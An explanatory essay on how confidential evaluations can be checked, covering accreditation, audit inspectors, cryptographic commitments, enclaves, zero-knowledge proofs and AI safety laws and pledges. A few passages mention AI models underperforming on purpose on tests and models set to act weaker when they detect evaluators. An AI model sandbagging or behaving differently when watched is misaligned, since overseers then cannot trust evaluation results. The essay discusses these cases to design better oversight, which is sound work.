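American hospitals that treat patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, must meet safety standards. A hospital can be inspected by a state agency or pay a private accreditor, usually the nonprofit Joint Commission. Joint Commission surveyors arrive unannounced, typically about every three years, and watch staff at work, read patients' records and inspect the building. The public can look up whether a hospital is accredited but usually cannot read the survey report, whereas state inspectors' findings are public.

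In April 2017, the agency that runs Medicare proposed that accreditors publish their reports. It withdrew the plan that August because federal law bars it from disclosing most accreditation surveys. Hospitals and accreditors argue that staff are more candid with surveyors if the findings stay private. That is plausible, but keeping the findings private leaves patients with little besides accredited status to judge a hospital by.

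In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), Lam and colleagues compared patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that state agencies had inspected. They used records of more than 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 and over who had come in for 15 common medical conditions or six common types of surgery.

| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
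|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the researchers' preset standard for statistical significance, and the ratings favoured the state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those accredited by its competitors. Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality and was only slightly associated with fewer readmissions.

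The same figures also support a reasonable defence of the accreditors. The gap in medical deaths narrowly missed the researchers' strict significance threshold, and if accreditation caused it, one life was saved for every 250 patients, a large benefit across millions of admissions. But the study was observational, and accredited hospitals tend to be larger and more urban, so differences other than accreditation could have created the gap or hidden a bigger one.

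The study shows that patients learn little about their chances from knowing which kind of inspector a hospital had. It cannot show that inspection is useless, because both groups of hospitals were inspected. Patients learn even less from accreditation when comparing two accredited hospitals, because accreditors rarely revoke it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that about 350 accredited hospitals had violated Medicare's requirements in 2014, and that the Joint Commission had revoked accreditation from fewer than 1% of hospitals found out of compliance. Medicare has state inspectors revisit a sample of accredited hospitals, a check similar to the repeat measurements in the Gujarat audit trial, but patients still see the word "accredited" on nearly every hospital's website.

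### Who could challenge the verdict

| | Huawei | Facebook, 2015–2017 | Accredited hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Products in British networks relevant to national security | The privacy programme as management described it | The accreditor's safety standards |
| Evidence | Source code, live databases and the centre's own tests | Management's assertions and tests that are mostly redacted | Site visits and patients' records |
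| Who got the details | Government and telephone companies | Facebook and the FTC | The hospital, the accreditor and, on request, Medicare |
| After a bad verdict | Repairs and closer monitoring | No bad verdict until the scandal | Usually a plan to correct the faults |

The telephone companies had both the detailed results and a strong reason to study them, since a flaw in Huawei's equipment could shut down their networks. Facebook's users had a similar interest but couldn't see the detailed results, while the FTC could see them but had little reason to investigate after PwC's favourable opinion. Even in Britain, the public had to trust the Board about which products the centre had examined, because the Cabinet Office refused to name them. It called the information commercially sensitive in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

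The consequences of a bad verdict also affect how willing inspectors are to give one. Losing accreditation can put a hospital's Medicare income at risk, and closing the only hospital in a town could harm more patients than its faults do. An accreditor therefore has a humane reason, as well as a commercial one, to leave a hospital's accreditation in place. The Oversight Board could say "limited assurance" without cutting off anyone's telephone service, and could repeat it each year until Huawei improved. An AI evaluator that can only pass a model or block its release would be in the accreditor's position, and might pass models it would have criticised if a milder verdict were available.

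## Can outsiders check a summary without seeing the secret?

The telephone companies could challenge the verdict on Huawei because they received the inspectors' detailed findings. Readers of a summary about AI risk can rarely rely on anyone with that access, so they need checks that work while the evidence stays secret. Some depend on institutions, such as a second evaluator or an official who inspects evaluators. Others depend on cryptography, which improved quickly in 2025 and 2026 but covers a much smaller part of an evaluation.

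### Repeating the work

A second evaluator is most useful if it has the same access as the first and reaches its judgement before reading the first one's. If it has less access, the developer can dismiss any disagreement by saying that the second evaluator missed the important evidence. The second evaluator should also use different tests, because evaluators with similar methods tend to make the same mistakes.

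A second team can save work by repeating only a random fifth of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If an evaluator reports 100 results and invented ten of them, repeating 20 tests has about a 90% chance of including at least one invented result. If the evaluator invented only three, the chance is 49%. Sampling is therefore better at catching widespread fraud than a few invented results. The second team also has to allow for chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

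Neither method helps if the developer hides the same evidence from both teams, but an employee might notice. While PwC was assessing Facebook's privacy controls, Facebook's executives already knew about Cambridge Analytica, and anyone who also knew what PwC had seen could have noticed what was missing. But few employees know both what the developer is hiding and what the evaluator has seen. An evaluator could make this more likely by letting more of the developer's staff read the unredacted report, in addition to interviewing some of them as METR does. Employees who speak up also need protection, since they risk losing their jobs and often valuable shares. Reporting to the evaluator is usually more useful than reporting to the press, because the evaluator can compare the claim with the secret evidence.

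### Who inspects the inspectors?

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron and other accounting scandals, to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors review a selection of finished audits and record a serious deficiency, known as a Part I.A finding, if the auditor gave its opinion without enough evidence.

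An auditor can therefore fail an inspection even if its opinion was correct. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, inspectors reviewed 312 audits in 2025, apparently those of the six largest firms, and only one led a company to correct its accounts. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research would have failed by a similar standard, although METR agreed with its conclusion.

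In 2025 the PCAOB examined 780 audits by 143 firms, and the deficiency rate fell sharply, as Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reported:

| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, over 100 clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, 100 clients or fewer | 53% | 32% |
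| Foreign members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Foreign firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

Ernst & Young's deficiency rate in PCAOB inspections fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then 5%, either because the audits got better or because the inspectors got more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the inspectors got more lenient. The chance of the last drop happening at random is about one in 6,000. If the Big Four had continued their earlier trend, their combined rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Meanwhile, the Trump administration's SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and a large law firm was telling auditors that there had "never been a better time" to contest findings.

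An audit firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to dispute it with the board. The board's reports on Deloitte and KPMG are dated 21 May 2026, but its report on Ernst & Young is dated 22 July. CLS Blue Sky Blog suggests that some firms may have used the interval to get findings removed, but calls this speculation.

Other figures don't settle the question. Inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, the two next-largest firms, so they had not stopped looking for problems. But regulators worldwide found problems in 35% of the audits they inspected at members of the six largest networks, up slightly from 34%, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. If the big networks had found a much better way to audit, audits abroad should have improved somewhat too. Changes made only at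 the American firms could also explain the difference. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said the board was still working out what had caused the results.

The PCAOB's reports are also public summaries of a confidential evaluation, and they go through their own version of publication review. The public cannot check them because the law keeps the drafts, the firms' objections and the board's reasons secret. However, companies that hire the Big Four may ask their auditors for the draft findings, and Congress could probably demand them. If AI evaluators had an inspector, someone outside it would need similar rights. Otherwise the public would have to trust the inspector's closed process instead of the evaluators'.

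It would also have far fewer cases. If it reopened ten AI evaluations in a year and found two deficient, the true deficiency rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Detailed criticism of each evaluation would therefore be more informative than a percentage. Even with hundreds of audits, the PCAOB's rates are hard to generalise from because it chooses audits largely by risk (Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

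### Waiting for the evidence

Some secrets lose their value with time. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November study to avoid helping other developers move faster, but in a year or two those developers will probably have caught up with much of it. An agreement could set a date for releasing the full report and let an independent body decide whether any passage should stay secret longer. For example, the body would withhold instructions for making a pathogen but release details of a superseded training method.

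Late release doesn't help anyone who has to decide now. The Senate's comparison of the two Iraq documents, for example, came after the war had begun. The main benefit is deterrence, because evaluators are likely to be more careful if they know other experts will read their reasoning in 2028.

The PCAOB also uses delay to get firms to fix problems. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them adequately. In January 2026 it posted two "expanded reports", its term for reports that now include such criticisms. An AI evaluator could agree to similar terms for weaknesses in a model's safeguards. The developer would have a reason to fix the weaknesses, and time to do so before attackers learned of them.

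Forecasts let outsiders check an evaluator without seeing any of its evidence. Suppose an evaluator says there is an 80% chance that a public model will pass a certain hacking test by June. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator scores 0.04 if a model passes and 0.64 if none does, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so an evaluator whose average over many forecasts is well below that has shown some skill. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress relied partly on scores for unreleased models. Once those models are public, outsiders can test them and see whether the trend held.

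A forecast based on secret evidence can give that evidence away. The evaluator can avoid this by writing the forecast down now, revealing nothing in the meantime, and later proving when it was written.

### Fixing a text with a hash

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters long in the common version called SHA-256. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but nobody can practically work backwards from the string or find another text that produces it. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string. An evaluator that publishes the hash of its report commits itself to the report's exact wording. If it later releases the report, readers can hash the text and compare the two strings.

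Anthropic could edit METR's summary of Claude Mythos 5.1, so it would have been useful for METR to publish a hash of its first draft. The hash would have revealed nothing about the draft's contents at the time. If METR had later got permission to release the draft, readers could have used the hash to confirm that it was the original and seen what Anthropic changed.

Hashing alone doesn't hide a short verdict. If the only possible grades are "low", "medium" and "high", anyone can hash all three words and see which one matches the published hash. The evaluator prevents this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and keeps the number secret until revealing both together.

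An evaluator can also hash each paragraph separately, with its own random number, and then hash the list of results. If the developer later redacts four paragraphs, the evaluator publishes the others along with the hashes of the missing four. Readers can recompute the final hash to confirm that nobody altered the visible paragraphs or removed any others.

A hash cannot show that the report was honest when it was written. An evaluator could publish hashes of a favourable and an unfavourable report, then reveal whichever turned out to be right. To prevent this, evaluators should publish one hash per evaluation, on a date they announce in advance.

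### Running the test in a sealed computer

A developer may not want to hand over a model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. An evaluator may not want to hand over its test questions, since the developer could train on them. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot look into or tamper with, so it can hold both. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system that works like this:

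1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The enclave starts up from public software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which software is running, so both sides know that the key belongs to a genuine enclave.
3. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single overall result.
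5. The enclave signs a record that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test, and the record goes into a public log.

A customer could later use the model inside another enclave and receive a signed record with each answer, showing that the answer came from the model that got that evaluation result. This would also catch an accidental mix-up between two versions of a model.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model, on Amazon's cloud computers. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors instead of a GPU, and the enclave itself only about doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

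The model fit into the enclave only after compression, which stores each weight less precisely. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the fuller version. The system can certify that one model is a compressed version of the other, but not that the two behave alike. If an evaluator tested the compressed model and the developer then released the full one, the test could understate a dangerous ability.

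Everyone also has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would make a false result less likely, but it would also make a leak more likely, because an attacker could get the secret by breaking any one maker's enclave.

### Proving a result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It lets a developer convince anyone that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the numbers used.

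Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take far fewer steps than doing it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer says that *A* times *B* equals *C*, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication by the usual method takes a billion steps. A checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes only three million steps. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, a wrong *C* has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing.

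In this example, the checker still sees the matrices. In a full system, the developer first publishes a hash-like commitment to the weights. It then runs the model, commits to the intermediate results, and answers random challenges about them in masked form. The challenges come from hashing the proof so far, so the developer cannot choose convenient ones and the checker does not have to be online.

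In 2024 South and colleagues showed how to use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a hidden model's test results, but Schnabl and colleagues say that approach is orders of magnitude slower than their own. Another 2024 system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights.

According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic publicly committed to building a prototype of "provable inference", a way to tie a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. In 2026 its researchers produced FlashProve, which Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable* alongside a rival system that Solberg built. FlashProve handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one GPU it proved about 111 tokens a second, in passages of 1,024 tokens, and each proof was 18.8 megabytes. A proof checker verified the mathematics of the protocol,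 but not the software that runs it.

| System | Model size (weights) | Speed and cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | 8 billion | 1.8 tokens a second; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Yes, if the enclave is secure |
| FlashProve | 401 billion | 111 tokens a second | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 tokens a second; about $1.56 per 100,000 tokens | No |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one proof | By design, but not yet fully proved |

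These systems are still slow compared with ordinary use. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient server takes to process the same text. But an evaluation needs far fewer answers than a popular chatbot gives. At Sable's price, proving 1,000 answers of 4,096 tokens each would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. By default, FlashProve proves only the next token after a passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice question.

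Long tests are harder to check, because an AI agent breaking into a simulated network may take hundreds of actions and read a great deal of text. Sable's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens and took 398 seconds. Sable also lacks secrecy, which is a serious problem for most developers. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a private model's weights. Sable therefore best suits models whose weights are already public.

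FlashProve and Sable also prove results about a slightly altered model. Ordinary AI models round numbers differently on different hardware, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of a 32-billion-weight model chose a different most likely token from the original 14% of the time, and FlashProve's version differed from the original at 7% to 9% of positions. For two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests, so the change may not matter for an overall score. It matters more if a developer proves a result for the altered version but sells the original.

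Song avoids the altered version by checking random pieces of the original model's calculation and allowing for rounding. If half the calculation is wrong, each check has an even chance of missing the problem, and the probability that 105 checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a developer that made 2⁶⁴ attempts to pass by luck would almost certainly fail. If only a tenth is wrong, reaching the same confidence takes 691 checks. The default settings aim to catch large-scale cheating, such as swapping in a model that takes less computation to run, so a developer could skip just under half of the work and still pass.

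### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can establish that a certain model got 12% on a certain test, but not that the test was a good one. If the model underperformed on purpose, the proof would still be valid, but the score would be misleading. Proofs also don't prevent ratings shopping unless a public log records each test before it begins.

The released model may also differ from the tested one. Customers of a private model cannot tell from its answers whether the company has substituted a cheaper version. Comparing statistical fingerprints of a model's internal activity can partly solve this problem. A study listed by the research programme MATS found that one such method, Activation-DiFR, almost always detected a heavily compressed model from two tokens of output. Song points out that fingerprinting requires the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which customers don't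 have. An embedded evaluator might have all three, and could periodically check that the company was still serving the tested model.

A model with the same weights can behave differently for different users. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, when Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026, it stated in the system card that the model's performance would silently degrade if a separate program detected that someone was using it to develop advanced language models. Another company could use the same technique without disclosing it, to recognise an evaluator and make a model look weaker than it is. A proof that covered only the weights would not detect this, so the proof would need to cover every program between the user and the model.

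Cryptography helps least with judgement. METR's conclusion that Opus 4 probably had no hidden goals rested on interviews, background knowledge and an argument about what the model could do. An enclave can't run that kind of reasoning as a program. A hash could show that METR had not changed its reasoning afterwards, and a proof could confirm some of the test scores behind it, but experts would still have to read the argument to judge whether it was sound.

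### Graders who see only public documents

Some graders avoid the problem of secrecy by using only what developers have published. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve developers' safety frameworks, which set out how each company will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company stated the maximum risk it would accept.

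Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%, so developers could improve a lot without devising new commitments.

Graders like these are good at finding missing or evasive promises. No developer committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. Graders can also compare a promise with a company's public conduct. xAI released Grok 4 without the document on test results that its framework had promised. An earlier draft of the framework had set limits on certain abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits on cyberattack abilities. The final version of the framework, published a month after the model, left the limits out.

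Readers can check all of these grades because Stelling and colleagues published the quotation and reasoning behind each of their 780 scores. No confidential evaluator has been able to do this. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A reader who suspects favouritism can look up G42's scores and judge them against the text.

The method cannot show what happens inside a company. A developer with careful staff but a short policy will score worse than a careless one with a thorough policy. The criteria mostly reward having a process, so a company can earn credit for a danger threshold that is far too high, or for promising an outside audit even if it then hires a weak auditor. Because the criteria are published, developers also know which sentences to add. A rise in a company's score from 18% to 40% may reflect better safety work or only better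 policy writing.

Public graders also disagree. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI counted only commitments in each company's framework, and Meta's were unusually explicit about how a disaster might unfold. AI Lab Watch considered a wider range of evidence, such as published safety research. Because both graders work from public material, readers can find out why they disagree. When two confidential evaluators disagree, readers may be unable to tell whether they used different standards or saw different evidence.

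## What do laws and pledges on AI require?

SaferAI could grade twelve developers' safety frameworks only because the developers had published them, mostly by choice. The European Union and several American states now require the largest developers to write down their safety plans, and some of the rules also call for outside evaluators. The rules differ most in who receives the full documents. European officials do, whereas California relies mainly on what the company publishes.

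### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

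The EU AI Act contains little detail about testing. The details are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that does not sign the Code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

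Under that chapter, a developer writes a general safety framework and a separate report on each model, which gives the model's test results and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives both documents unredacted unless a national security law requires redactions. Its officials must keep the contents confidential.

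The Code also calls for qualified, independent outsiders to test each model, as well as the developer's own staff. A developer can skip outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is hard to do without while evaluators are scarce, but it lets a developer avoid outside testing by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office could notice this, because the developer has to justify the omission to it.

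If outside evaluators tested the model, the developer's report must include whatever they wrote, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators are also supposed to keep control over publishing their findings. These requirements are stronger than the terms METR accepted in May 2026, which let Anthropic veto publication.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Developers must publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as" this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the Code doesn't require them to mark or explain the cuts. A European reader is therefore roughly like someone who has a company's SOC 3 report, while the AI Office has the equivalent of the SOC 2 report. The AI Office also has powers that a payroll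 company's customers lack, since the Commission can demand access to a model, run its own tests and appoint experts to help.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its strictest rules are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The company must explain in the framework how it uses outside evaluators and state in the report how far they were involved, but neither rule requires it to use any. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

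A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. No official automatically receives the full text. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. From 2027, it will publish an anonymised overview of the incidents each year.

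The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rule is the most relevant to public summaries, but it has a wide exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. For example, Anthropic claimed in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". If challenged, the company could reply that this was its honest best estimate. It could also argue that the speed of research is not itself a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A court would probably punish a developer only for a statement that differed much more from its private view.

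The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

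The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The law takes effect at the same time as New York's, and the audits begin in 2028. Their value will depend largely on what auditors measure the company against. SaferAI gave the median framework 18%, so an auditor who checked only whether a company had followed its own rules could truthfully report full compliance with a very weak framework. Even that narrow check would catch some failures, such as xAI's release of Grok 4 without a document promised in its framework.

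These state laws may not last. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, written for a privacy professionals' association, that Congress has already tried to override state rules on AI and that President Trump still opposes a federal law to replace them.

### Who reads what

In each regime below, the company being examined decides what to cut from the public version. The table includes the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, because its audits have produced several years of evidence.

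| Regime | Who gets the full document | Must the company explain cuts? | What the public gets | If the company misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The AI Office | No | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, mainly for misleading officials |
| California SB 53 | Nobody automatically; the company keeps it for five years | Yes, publicly | The framework and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
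| Digital Services Act | The Commission and a national regulator | Yes, but only to regulators | The audit report, minus confidential passages | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| White House Accord | A committee of the company's board | No rule | Nothing required | No penalty |

The EU's AI Act allows fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information, but neither the Act nor the Code has a specific rule against a misleading public summary. Other European laws, such as those on consumer protection, might cover one. California has a specific rule against misleading summaries, but its attorney general would struggle to spot a violation without the full text. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to send the unredacted report to an official and making them liable if the public version gave a different impression.

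The penalties also differ greatly. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, while California's $1 million fine is about ten minutes of revenue. California's fine is therefore unlikely to deter a large developer unless the publicity hurts more than the payment.

Neither the EU nor California requires evaluators to provide a statement about redactions, though METR has done so voluntarily. In California, the company that makes the redactions also explains them. It may accurately describe redacted material as a trade secret without mentioning that the material was also the best evidence of danger.

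### Compulsory audits of online platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The company chooses the auditor, which must not have sold it related services in the previous 12 months. The auditor may not accept a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. For each legal duty, such as explaining why a post was removed or assessing the platform's risks to elections and children, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

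Most of the first reports came out in late November 2024. The big accounting firms did much of the auditing. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired the consultancy FTI, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which specializes in testing algorithms.

Several of the services received a negative opinion overall, so auditors whom the companies had picked and paid were willing to publish bad news, which such reviewers rarely did about mortgage bonds or Facebook's privacy programme. The negative opinions are partly explained by the rule that a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 50 duties and a 97% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, would pass all 50 only about 22% of the time. An overall "negative" may therefore mean one late form or a dozen serious breaches, but readers can usually tell which from the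 separate conclusions, which are public.

Regulators also receive the complete report, so an auditor that ignored an obvious breach would risk embarrassment. A platform that gets anything less than a fully positive opinion has a month to say what it will do about the recommendations or justify rejecting them. These consequences are mild enough that an auditor can criticise a client without putting it out of business.

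The audits have been weakest on the broadest questions. In *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (2025), Daniel Holznagel, a German judge and legal scholar, criticised auditors for declining to reach conclusions on some duties because the Commission was already investigating them, and for relying on the platforms' own benchmarks where the law was vague. An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a complaints form, but needs a standard to judge whether the platform has done enough to protect teenagers' mental health. If the platform supplies that standard, the audit resembles PwC's assessment of Facebook.

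Before the first reports appeared, Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann had similarly warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional audit firms would bring standardised methods and tight timetables that would crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. Leaving out the duties under investigation is more defensible, since an auditor might prejudice a legal case. But the public then learns least from the audit about the conduct that worries regulators most.

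The Commission has not relied on the audits to find wrongdoing. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier, before the first audits were complete. So far, the audits may have helped mainly by forcing companies to document how they meet each duty. Such documentation would be useful for AI but insufficient, because the most important questions about a model resemble the ones these auditors handled worst.

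### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but on 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures.

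The accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they hack into systems without permission. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers. None of the layers requires a report to the public or to a government agency, so a company could comply with the whole accord and publish nothing about what its auditor found.

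Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to reports by Semafor and Politico cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. Meta had refused the European Code, under which officials receive the full reports, whereas under the accord the company's own directors receive them.

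The original text had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that in December the six companies agreed on some with a White House task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have the board committee meet. The agreement sets no date for the audits. The companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, and they will write the standards themselves.

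The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were doing "tremendous self-policing". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Federal Trade Commission might bring a case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have had an audit, as it did against Facebook over its privacy claims. But Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the commission.

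The accord still has some value. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "in many ways a positive step" (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Six competitors have accepted in writing that their own checks are not enough, and journalists can ask each of them in January whom it hired. Future legislators can also cite the accord's statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. One critic, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change to the race that drives developers' unsafe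 decisions can reduce AI's risks and harms, according to Duball.

The accord's biggest gap is its failure to define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that it does not say who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help a developer design its controls, agree to examine only a few of them, and then report on them favourably. Desai's company sells AI assessments, so stricter qualifications could bring it business. The criticism is still correct, and the gap is easy to fill. The Digital Services Act takes only a few lines to bar auditors who have recently consulted for the company they audit and to ban fees that depend on the audit's result.

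### Standards that a law could borrow

The four AI assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, offer a way to specify how deep an audit must go. They run from a short examination of one system to continuous checking that could withstand deliberate deception. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including its security and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

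An assurance level is useful because it separates how hard the auditors looked from what they found. A plain pass would not distinguish "no serious problems, level 1" from "no serious problems, level 3", which are very different results. With a published scale, the Huawei centre's Oversight Board might not have had to explain "limited assurance" at such length. A scale could also stop a developer from advertising a three-week test as a thorough investigation. The accord's promise of an external auditor could be met by an audit at any level, or even by one too shallow to reach the scale's lowest level.

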